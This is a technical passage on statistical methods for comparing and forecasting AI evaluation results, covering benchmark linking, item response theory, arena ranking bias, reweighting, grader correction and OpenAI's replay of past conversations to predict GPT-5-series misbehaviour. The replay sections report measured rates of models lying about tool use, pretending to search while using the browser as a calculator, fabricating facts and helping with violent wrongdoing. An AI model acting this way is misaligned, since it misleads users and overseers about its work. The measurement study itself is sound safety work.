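Three anchors also leave wide uncertainty, even though the line in the example fits them perfectly. A straight line has two unknowns, so three models leave only one piece of information about how far models scatter around it. If the middle model had scored 34 on the new test instead of 33, the best-fitting slope would still be 0.8, but its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.07 to 1.53. The 95% range for A's converted score would be about 25 to 50. A one-point change is small, since the standard error of a score near 50% on a 400-question test is 2.5 points.

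The position of the anchors matters as much as their number. With a typical scatter of $s$ around the line and old scores $x_i$, the standard error of the slope is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}}$$

Using anchor models with old scores of 20, 50 and 80 instead of 40, 50 and 60 would cut the standard error of the slope to a third. Achieving the same reduction with the original spread of scores would take 27 models. The wider anchors would also cover an old score of 70.

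### The METR and MMLU links

Published links often have few anchors too. Costa (2026) examined two such links in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of public evidence up to August 2026. One connects versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the time horizon measure used by METR, a research organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Seven systems had results under both versions.

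On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new version's horizons against the old version's was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. At 1.206, a doubling under the old version corresponds to a factor of 2.3 under the new one, and a 16-fold increase to a factor of 28. Combining old values for early models with new values for later ones would therefore make part of the change in the test look like progress.

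The other link uses six systems to connect MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Its slope depends on the scale used for the scores. The slope is 1.312 in percentages, so a 10-point gap on MMLU becomes about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. It is 0.976 in log-odds, which stretch differences near 0% and 100%, and on that scale the new test looks harder by a constant amount. It is 1.984 in logarithms of the percentages. Log-odds are a natural choice for scores with a floor and a ceiling, but Costa notes that this does not make them the only correct one. MMLU-Pro also changed the questions, the answer options and the amount of reasoning required, so the two tests may not measure quite the same thing.

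Costa calculated the smallest departure from a slope of 1 that each link could detect with 80% power, and the number of systems needed to detect a departure of 0.1.

| Link | Systems | 95% interval for the slope | Detectable departure | Systems needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR 1.0 to 1.1 (logarithms) | 7 | 1.021 to 1.390 | 0.252 | 31 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro (log-odds) | 6 | 0.793 to 1.159 | 0.248 | 23 |

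The MMLU interval includes slopes of both 1 and 0.8, so it does not establish that the new test is harder by a constant amount. Costa also reports the power of each link to detect the departure it found, 63% for METR and 6% for MMLU. These figures are calculated from the same slopes and standard errors as the intervals, so they add no evidence. The numbers in the last column are calculated as if further systems would have the same scatter and the same spread of scores. A wider spread would reduce these numbers.

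The METR result is fairly robust for such a small sample, since the slope stays between 1.126 and 1.275 when any one system is left out. Costa's regression treats the old scores as free of error. Errors in them would usually flatten the slope, so correcting for them would probably move it further from 1.

### Item response theory

A link between total scores ignores which questions each model got right. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, places every question and every test-taker on one scale. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use this form:

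$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty. The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the chance of a right answer rises around that difficulty, and $c$ is the chance that a very weak model gets the question right, for example by guessing. If $c$ is zero, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when $a$ is 1 and 88% when $a$ is 2.

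To compare A and B, testers find the ability that best fits A's answers to the old questions, then do the same for B and the new questions. The comparison is fair only if the difficulties of both sets are on the same scale. The answers alone do not fix that scale, because adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves $\theta-b$ unchanged, and doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves $a(\theta-b)$ unchanged.

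Analysts therefore have to set a zero and a unit themselves, often by giving the models an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they did this separately for a group of 2023 models and a group of 2026 models, both groups would average zero and all the progress between them would vanish. Common questions or common models supply the two numbers, $u$ and $v$, that convert one scale to the other:

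$$\theta_{\text{new}} = u\,\theta_{\text{old}} + v$$

Li and colleagues used answers from more than 3,000 models to every question in five benchmarks. They split the questions into batches, analysed each batch separately and used the shared models to link the results. A program could then choose the most informative next question for each model, so two models could answer largely different questions and still get comparable scores. On HellaSwag, for which they analysed 5,600 questions, ability estimates from about 41 questions per model differed from the full-set estimates by an average of 0.157 on a scale from roughly −3 to 3.

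Duolingo has hundreds of thousands of test-takers each quarter, while most AI comparisons have far fewer models. Costa cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made the estimated difficulties and rankings unstable.

### The Rosetta Stone method

Developers often publish only a total score for each benchmark, and no single benchmark covers all models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each whole benchmark as if it were one question:

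$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale if other models connect their benchmarks. To strengthen these connections, they left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

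On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (at high reasoning effort) has 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, and 8% and 68% on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.4 and a slope of 3. The same difference in capability can therefore correspond to a predicted gap of 10 points on an easy benchmark and 60 on a hard one.

The overall trend does not depend on a few benchmarks. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time, and the estimated yearly rise at the frontier stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the fits. The estimate with every benchmark included was 0.55. Individual positions are less certain at the ends of the scale. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data as well as the curve did, and the two can differ most where scores approach those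 limits. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them.

Linking does not remove sampling mismatches from the scores it uses. Ho and colleagues took many of their scores from outside sources that had used different prompts and software for different models. When a model had results under several settings, they used the highest, which favours models tested under more settings.

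The result also depends on which benchmarks the analyst includes and how often. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. Lin and Lin (2026) measured such effects in *Balance of Benchmarks*, using 5,371 scores that developers had reported. When they added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions cut this to 0.63 places. This weighting could make the problem worse when models had reported different benchmarks from a group of similar ones, so Lin and Lin calculated separate weights for each model. The weighting protected the ranking from duplicates but predicted results on new benchmarks no better than equal weighting.

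### Retired models in arena rankings

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, ranks models without a fixed test. Users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site then fits the Bradley-Terry model, in which each model $i$ has a strength $\pi_i$ and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

If $\theta$ is the logarithm of the strength, this is the item response theory formula with $a=1$ and $c=0$, with the opponent in place of the question. Two models that were never matched against each other can be compared through common opponents. This relies on the prompts staying similar over time, because a model no longer on the site was judged only on prompts from the period when it was there.

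In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated a change in the mix of prompts. Four models competed in 1,000 contests, mostly on one type of task, then in 1,000 more that shifted towards another type. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first type and a 20% chance on the second, so it would win 55% of their contests if the two types were equally common. When D retired after the first 1,000 contests, B kept its earlier wins and didn't meet D in the second 1,000, when more of the tasks favoured D. B and C ranked higher, and A and D lower, than in a simulation where all four models stayed.

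Retiring models can also leave two groups of models with no comparisons between them. The data then cannot determine the difference between the groups, because each group's scale has its own zero point. The same problem arises if one group has won every contest against the other.

The simulations show that such distortion is possible, but not how large it was on the real site. Singh and colleagues treat the ranking with no retirements as the true one, though it too mixes old and new prompts. A ranking for present use would need to weight prompts to match the current mix. The conditions for distortion did exist on the site. The types of prompt had changed, and 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though the site's published code listed only 47 as retired. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models, and they say this experience led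 to the study.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that some developers tested many unreleased variants and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their ratings had independent errors, the highest rating would be about two standard errors too high on average.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to mark retired models and explain more clearly how it retires them. It also planned to state that every developer may test several variants before release, and argued that the selection bias from this "vanishes rapidly". The bias does shrink once the votes cast after a developer chooses a variant outnumber those cast before. Marking a retired model warns readers that its rating may be out of date, but does not correct the rating or its effect on other models' ratings.

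### Behaviours that need separate scales

One scale works reasonably well for capability because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues' single capability number explained an average of 71% of the variation. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

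Refusing harmful requests, flattering users and seeking unnecessary access are less likely to rise and fall together, because developers can change one through fine-tuning without changing the others to the same degree. A strict model may also refuse both more harmful requests and more harmless ones, so it does better on one half of a safety test and worse on the other. A single ability scale cannot represent this if every question has a positive discrimination, because a higher position on the scale then raises the chance of passing every question.

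The correlation $\rho$ between two sets of scores across models determines how well a linear formula can predict one set from the other. The typical error of the best linear prediction is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the spread of the scores it predicts. That is 31% of the spread when the correlation is 0.95 and 95% when it is 0.3, which is hardly better than predicting the average score for every model.

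Testers can still link two tests of one narrowly defined behaviour, such as two sets of requests for the same kind of dangerous advice. "Difficulty" then means how readily a request draws out the behaviour. The models run on both tests must differ in that behaviour, even if they already differ widely in capability. If they all refuse between 97% and 99% of the old requests, their scores provide almost no basis for converting a refusal rate of 80% from one test to the other.

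## Reweighting test results to match the prompts of interest

Linking puts scores from two tests on one scale, but it does not make either test resemble real use. If a test contains the right kinds of prompts in the wrong proportions, testers can correct the result afterwards by giving some answers more weight.

### Post-stratification

In post-stratification, testers sort the answers into strata after the test, calculate the failure rate in each stratum, and combine these rates in the proportions of the target distribution. This is the same as giving every answer in stratum $k$ the weight

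$$v_k = \frac{W_k}{w_k}$$

where $W_k$ is the stratum's share of the target and $w_k$ its share of the sample. With $y_i = 1$ if answer $i$ is a failure and 0 if not, the weighted failure rate is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i v_i y_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

In the invented homework and medicine example, version B seemed to fail more often than version A only because it got more medical prompts. Suppose real use is 80% homework and 20% medicine.

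| | Homework weight | Medicine weight | Unweighted rate | Weighted rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.80 / 0.75 = 1.07 | 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80 | 6% | 5.6% | 395 of 400 |
| Version B | 0.80 / 0.25 = 3.20 | 0.20 / 0.75 = 0.27 | 10% | 5.6% | 153 of 400 |

Both versions come to 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 12% = 5.6%, and the 4-point gap disappears. The last column comes from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i v_i)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

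Unequal weights reduce precision because the result then depends mostly on the answers with large weights. A's sample was already close to the target mix, so it loses almost no precision. B's 100 homework answers have to represent 80% of real use, so its 400 answers give only about as much precision as 153 equally weighted ones.

Calculated stratum by stratum, the standard error is 1.1 points for A and 1.6 for B. The difference between them is therefore zero with a standard error of 2.0 points, and its 95% interval runs from −3.8 to 3.8. Reweighting has removed the bias from the mix, but B could still be nearly 4 points better or worse than A. (Putting the effective sample sizes into the simple formula gives 2.2 points instead of 2.0. That formula assumes that results vary equally in every stratum, and here the heavily weighted homework answers vary less.)

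Reweighting can also reverse a result. In the variant where B improved on medicine and failed 8% of those prompts, its unweighted failure rate was 7%, one point worse than A's. Its weighted rate was 4.8%, 0.8 points better than A's.

The target shares are usually estimates too. If testers classify 1,000 randomly chosen messages from real use and find that 20% are about medicine, that share has a standard error of 1.3 points. The two strata's failure rates differ by 8 points, so this adds only about 0.1 points of error to each weighted rate. A classifier that often puts messages in the wrong stratum would distort the weighted rates more. Testers should use the same classifier for the test prompts and the real messages.

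### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting works only if the model's failure rate within each stratum is the same in the test as in use. When the revised results of GPT-4's prime-number test were weighted to the natural share of primes (about 11%), the March version's accuracy was 73%. With Narayanan and Kapoor's harder composites, the same weights would have given an accuracy of little more than 11%.

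The test must also contain every kind of prompt that occurs in the target, a condition called overlap. The original set of 500 primes contained no composites, so their weight would have been 0.89 divided by zero. Reweighting cannot estimate the failure rate for a kind of prompt that is absent from the sample.

Both conditions are hard to meet at once because dividing the strata more finely makes each one more uniform but leaves some with one prompt or none.

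### Importance weights

Importance weighting takes this division to its limit and gives each context $c$ its own weight:

$$v(c) = \frac{D_{\text{target}}(c)}{D_{\text{test}}(c)}$$

If all prompts in a stratum have the same weight, this is post-stratification.

Testers can't count how often a particular paragraph occurs in real use, so they have to estimate the ratio. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish test prompts from real ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a prompt a probability $p$ of being real, the weight is $p/(1-p)$, so a prompt with a probability of 80% counts four times. If the classifier can identify almost every prompt correctly, the weights become extreme, which is a sign that the two sets hardly overlap. This would probably happen with the WildChat prompts from different places, which scored only 0.05 on Seegmiller and Preum's measure of similarity.

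In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used importance weights to predict a model's score on one programming benchmark from its results on another. They trained a neural network on each benchmark's prompts to estimate how likely a prompt was under that benchmark, and used the ratio of the two estimates as the prompt's weight. They tested four CodeLlama models on BigCodeBench (1,140 prompts) and on a combined set of 992 prompts from HumanEval and EvoEval, predicting each set from the other. On CodeBLEU, which measures how closely code resembles a reference solution, the predictions were off by an average of 1.1 points out of 100. The researchers measured the share of problems solved in a single attempt only for the smallest model, and those predictions were off by about 2 points.

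The weights probably contributed little to this accuracy. Shi and colleagues do not report the error of an unweighted average, but three of their comparison methods, including linear regression, had errors of exactly equal size and opposite sign when the two benchmarks were swapped. An unweighted average would do the same, because swapping the benchmarks only changes the sign of the gap between their averages. These methods missed by an average of 1.7 points, so the benchmarks' averages probably differed by only that much before weighting, which would mean weighting removed about a third of the gap. With only 100 prompts from each set, the error reached 17 points.

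### Rare strata and trimmed weights

A few prompts can dominate a weighted result. Suppose only four of a test's 400 prompts concern personal crises, a topic that makes up 20% of real use. Each of the four gets a weight of 20, so a failure on one adds 5 points to the weighted failure rate. If the model fails on 25% of crisis prompts and 5% of the others, its true failure rate in use is 9%, and the weighted estimate has a standard error of 4.4 points.

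In 32% of such tests, the model passes all four crisis prompts. The estimate is then around 4%, and the standard error that testers would calculate from the data is only about 0.9 points, so the wrong estimate looks precise. The effective sample size of 86 gives some warning, but it depends only on the weights, so it understates the problem when the heavily weighted answers also vary the most, as they do here.

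Testers can reduce the standard error by trimming, which lowers every weight above a cap to the cap. A cap of 5 reduces the standard error from 4.4 to 1.6 points. But crisis prompts then count for only 6% of the total instead of 20%, so the estimate will average 6.2% when the true rate is 9%. Counting both bias and chance, the typical error falls from 4.4 to 3.3 points. With ten times as many prompts in the same proportions, trimming would instead raise the typical error from 1.4 to 2.9 points, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not bias.

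If testers apply the same trimmed weights to two models, the comparison is still fair, but it applies to a mix of prompts in which crises are rare. Adding 40 crisis prompts to the test would be better than trimming, since it would also reduce the standard error to 1.6 points, but without introducing bias.

Shi and colleagues capped their weights at the 90th percentile, which they chose after trying five caps on the same data. The other four caps gave average errors of 2.2 to 2.8 points, probably more than the unweighted average would have given. Their average error of 1.1 points is therefore likely to be an underestimate.

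### Adding cheap grades to a few trusted labels

Testers often have thousands of answers graded by a model but only a few hundred labelled by people. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - g_i)$$

Here $g$ is the grader's verdict and $y$ is the trusted label. The first term is the failure rate according to the grader, and the second corrects that rate for the grader's average error on the labelled answers.

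Suppose a grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly marks 5% of good answers as failures. If 10% of answers are failures, the grader reports 12.5%, and the labelled answers show that this is 2.5 points too high on average. With 10,000 graded and 200 labelled answers, the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 2.1 from the 200 labels alone. This improvement is modest, equivalent to adding about 70 labels, because the grader is wrong about 6.5% of answers, not much less than the 10% failure rate.

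Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, developed a related method called LACE. It estimates a model's accuracy separately for each level of difficulty or each subject, and it uses several cheap signals at once, such as a grading model's scores, comparisons with other models' answers and the model's stated confidence. At each level, the estimate is

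$$\hat\theta = \bar y_L - \beta\,(\bar S_L - \bar S_T)$$

where $\bar y_L$ is the accuracy on the labelled questions, and $\bar S_L$ and $\bar S_T$ are the average signals on the labelled questions and on all questions. If the labelled questions happened to get higher grades than the rest, LACE lowers the accuracy measured on them. The coefficient $\beta$, fitted separately around each level, determines by how much. The signals may be badly biased without biasing the result, because the term in brackets averages zero when the labelled questions are a random sample.

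Zhang and colleagues tested LACE with three models on eight benchmarks, using 500 questions from each and trusted labels for 50, 100 or 200 of them. The average squared error was 5.5 times smaller than with the trusted labels alone, so the typical error was less than half as large. But these figures are for estimating the models' accuracy on the same 500 questions. For other questions of the same kind, their formula limits the reduction in squared error with 200 labels to a factor of 2.5, because LACE's additional signals cannot reduce the chance error from drawing those 500.

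To estimate performance in use, LACE can also weight each question by its share of the target prompts divided by its share of the test sample. Zhang and colleagues derived this version but did not test it.

### When the labelled answers come from a different mix

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the graded ones. Suppose a grader overstates the failure rate by 1 point on homework and understates it by 5 on medicine, and the labelled answers are split evenly between the two. The average correction is +2 points, but if the prompts of interest are 80% homework and 20% medicine, it should be +0.2.

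A doubly robust estimate weights the corrections to match the target:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,(y_i - g_i)$$

The $N$ graded answers must come from the target mix. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the weights are correct or the grader's verdicts are right on average for every kind of prompt.

Weighting by prompt topic cannot correct for a labelled set that contains too many failures within each topic. Testers may create such a set on purpose, because a random sample would contain few failures on which to check the grader. Suppose half of the labelled answers are failures. The example grader, which catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of other answers, would flag 42.5% of this set, so the average correction would be +7.5 points. In real use, where 10% of answers are failures, it would flag 12.5%,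 so the correction should be −2.5 points.

| Method | Estimate (true rate 10%) | What must be the same in both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's verdicts alone | 12.5% | (uses no labels) |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | The grader's average error |
| Share of true failures among answers that the grader passed and failed | 27% | Those two shares |
| Correction for the grader's error rates | 10% | The grader's error rates |

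Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the last method, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It rearranges the earlier formula for a grader's measured rate $m$, in which $s$ is the share of failures caught and $u$ the share of good answers wrongly failed:

$$\hat f = \frac{m-u}{s-u}$$

In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the true accuracy in the test at 50% and varied it in the labelled set from 25% to 75%, and only this correction stayed unbiased across that range.

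Correcting the verdicts this way is less precise than prediction-powered inference when both are valid. With 200 randomly chosen labels and 10,000 graded answers, the standard error for the invented grader would be 2.3 points, slightly larger than with the labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected verdicts are more precise than the same number of human labels, assuming an unlimited number of graded answers. If a grader is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, their formula requires an accuracy of at least 85%. At 90%, the corrected verdicts are more precise only for rates between 17% and 83%, a range that excludes most rare failures. None of the seven grading models they tried met the condition on data from Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini did on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

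The correction also fails if the grader's error rates change with the mix. Suppose a grader never fails a good answer, but catches 90% of failures on homework and only 60% on medicine. In the example with 80% homework, it would report a failure rate of 4.3%. Testers who had calibrated it on homework alone would correct this to 4.8%, but the true rate is 5.6%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the type of prompt and the length or style of an answer can affect a grader's error rates. They suggest estimating these rates and correcting the results in each stratum, then combining the corrected results. Testers would then need labelled failures and labelled good answers from every stratum.

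### Labels from an older model

Testers sometimes want to know a new model's failure rate when people have labelled only an old model's answers. In principle, a doubly robust estimate can use the old labels by weighting each old answer by the probability that the new model would write it, divided by the probability that the old model would. In practice, these ratios are useless for long answers. If the new model gives each token of a 500-token answer a probability 1% lower than the old model does, the ratio for the whole answer is below 0.01. Most old answers then get almost no weight, and a few get a great deal. Many commercial providers also do not reveal the probabilities.

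*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) replaces the ratios with weights based on meaning. It represents each prompt and answer as an embedding, then weights the labelled answers so that, as a group, they are as close as possible to the new model's answers. It uses these weights to average the grader's errors. This relies on the grader making similar errors on answers with similar meanings.

Xiang and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer a model's answers to those of other models. They had several small models grade each comparison by vote, then corrected the result with human labels of different models' answers. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

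| Answers under test | Prediction-powered | Doubly robust | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans | 9.7 | 12.3 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.8 | 9.3 | 1.3 |

OTROPE had the smallest error in every row, but errors of 7 to 9 points are too large to tell most versions of a model apart. The result also depends on the embeddings. When Xiang and colleagues replaced them with simple word counts, the error for GPT-4 rose from 2.9 to 11.4 points, while the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 0.7. They assume that the old and new prompts come from the same distribution, so the experiments show that the method can correct for changed answers, but don't show whether it can correct for a changed mix of requests.

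If testers can still run the new model, they can generate new answers instead of reweighting old ones. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared the two approaches in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five model configurations, one of them deliberately unhelpful. A cheap grader scored every answer, and GPT-5 supplied trusted scores for between 5% and 50% of the sample. Landesberg and Narayan used the trusted scores to convert the cheap grader's scores into estimates of what GPT-5 would have given, adjusting for answer length because graders tend to favour long answers.

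Landesberg and Narayan ranked pairs of configurations correctly 94% of the time using new answers and converted scores, but 47% of the time using weighted old answers, which is about the same as chance. Doubly robust estimates, which combined old and new answers, did no better than new answers alone.

The original weights gave an effective sample size of less than 1% of the answers. Smoothing the weights raised this to more than 80%, but the rankings remained close to chance. Landesberg and Narayan blame poor overlap, since only 19% to 49% of the old answers were typical of the new configurations. Smoothing also makes the weights more equal, and equal weights make no correction, so a high effective sample size is reassuring only if testers did not get it by altering the weights.

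The trusted scores came from GPT-5, so the study shows that a cheap grader can predict an expensive grader's scores, but not that it can predict human judgment.

Landesberg and Narayan also propose that testers check converted scores before applying them to a new model, period or group of users. Testers obtain trusted scores for a small sample of the new answers and calculate the average error of the converted scores. If this error differs significantly from zero, they either fit the conversion again or make no claim about the absolute score. In the experiment, the unhelpful configuration failed this check because its converted scores were far too high, and the other three new configurations passed.

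A small sample can miss important errors. For the hypothetical grader that catches 80% of failures, testers would need about 200 trusted labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in its average error. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel across strata, so a grader that passes the check on one mix of prompts may still be biased on another.

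## Replaying past conversations with a new model

Testers don't need to reweight a test if its prompts are a random sample of real use. A developer that keeps records of past conversations can draw such a sample, have a new model answer in place of the old one, and count the failures before release. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues used it to forecast how often three successive models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave in ChatGPT, then compared the forecasts with the rates in real use.

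### From a past conversation to a forecast

Suppose model Y is in use and model X is about to replace it. The procedure has five steps.

1. Testers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. X writes the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
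4. Testers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the grader's instructions for each item. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, testers run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the rates.

For example, a user might ask Y for a spreadsheet formula, get one, and reply that it doesn't work. If testers sample the user's second message, they give X the request, Y's formula and the complaint, and X has to answer the complaint.

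Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of a behaviour when X answers contexts from Y's traffic, and $r(X)$ the rate once people are using X. In the notation of the first section,

$$r(X \to Y) = \sum_c D_Y(c)\, q_{\text{sim}}(c; X), \qquad r(X) = \sum_c D_X(c)\, q_{\text{real}}(c; X)$$

Both sides of the comparison use the same model and grader. Apart from chance, the forecast can be wrong because people bring different contexts to the new model than to the old one ($D_Y$ and $D_X$), or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the product ($q_{\text{sim}}$ and $q_{\text{real}}$).

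The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, after software had removed names and other identifying details. All four models were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

| Model | Dates of the conversations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
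| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last response in each conversation.

The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It leaves out Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own staff, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that uses the models through the API, and the coding agent Codex. It also leaves out all conversations with attached files, because the researchers' software could not process them. The real rates come from the same kinds of conversations, so the study doesn't show how well replay would predict a model's behaviour when it reads a user's documents.

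### Forecasting the direction of change

The easiest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulated rates of the old and new models and checked the result against Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test made up of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The test covers nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three changes of model.

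| Comparisons | Replay right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| The same as the second row, GPT-5.4 only | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremism. No model failed any of the test's extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. Replay used 200,000 ordinary conversations, which included enough relevant cases, though only a few, to predict the direction correctly.

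Replay was right and Challenging Prompts wrong in five of the 13 cases, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good, a split this uneven would have a probability of 6% under the exact McNemar test. The test treats the cases as independent, but the same categories appear several times. The evidence for a difference is therefore weaker than the percentages of 92% and 54% suggest. Nine of the 13 cases are also retrospective, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were already in use when the researchers simulated them.

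For the 14 smaller changes, replay got the direction right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times. Small changes matter less to release decisions, but nobody knows in advance which changes will be small.

### Forecasting the rate itself

Replay also produces numerical forecasts that testers can check directly. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 beside the rates for GPT-5.2, the model it replaced, in cases per 100,000 responses.

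| Behaviour | Forecast | GPT-5.2's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures the error in each forecast by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. A forecast of 10 is off by a factor of 1.5 if the real rate is 15 or 6.7. The median error over all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, and the forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

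Both figures are less impressive than they seem. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000, and when categories differ that much, any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will have a high correlation. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 also gives a median error of 1.5, calculated from the published rates.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a steep drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled. Chance cannot explain an error this large, because 200,000 replayed conversations would have produced about 70 cases at the real rate, while the forecast corresponds to three or four.

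### The preregistered tests

To guard against choosing a favourable analysis afterwards, the researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and tests on a public site. They scored each forecast $p$ against the observed share $\hat\theta$ with

$$L = -\big[\hat\theta \ln p + (1-\hat\theta)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. For each category, they subtracted a rival method's score from replay's, then averaged the differences. If the two methods were equally good, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. They reversed the signs in every possible combination and counted how often the resulting average favoured replay at least as much as the actual average did.

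Replay was compared mainly with a forecast that nothing would change. Replay had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave p = 0.657. Common behaviours have the most influence on this average. In units of 0.0001, replay did worse by 10.0 on fabricated facts and 5.7 on calculator hacking, and better by 9.7 on lying about tools. The other 17 categories together came to only about 0.5. Because the test depends on three categories, it can neither establish nor rule out an advantage for replay.

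Replay did better than rates forecast from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). How much confidence that p-value deserves depends on the history of the two tests.

| Stage | p against no change | p against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March 2026 | 0.642 | 0.135 |
| Revised forecasts of 20 April | 0.199 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.657 | 0.047 |

The researchers say they registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The categories, measurement dates and tests stayed the same. The researchers therefore made the final forecasts after the release, but without having seen the real rates.

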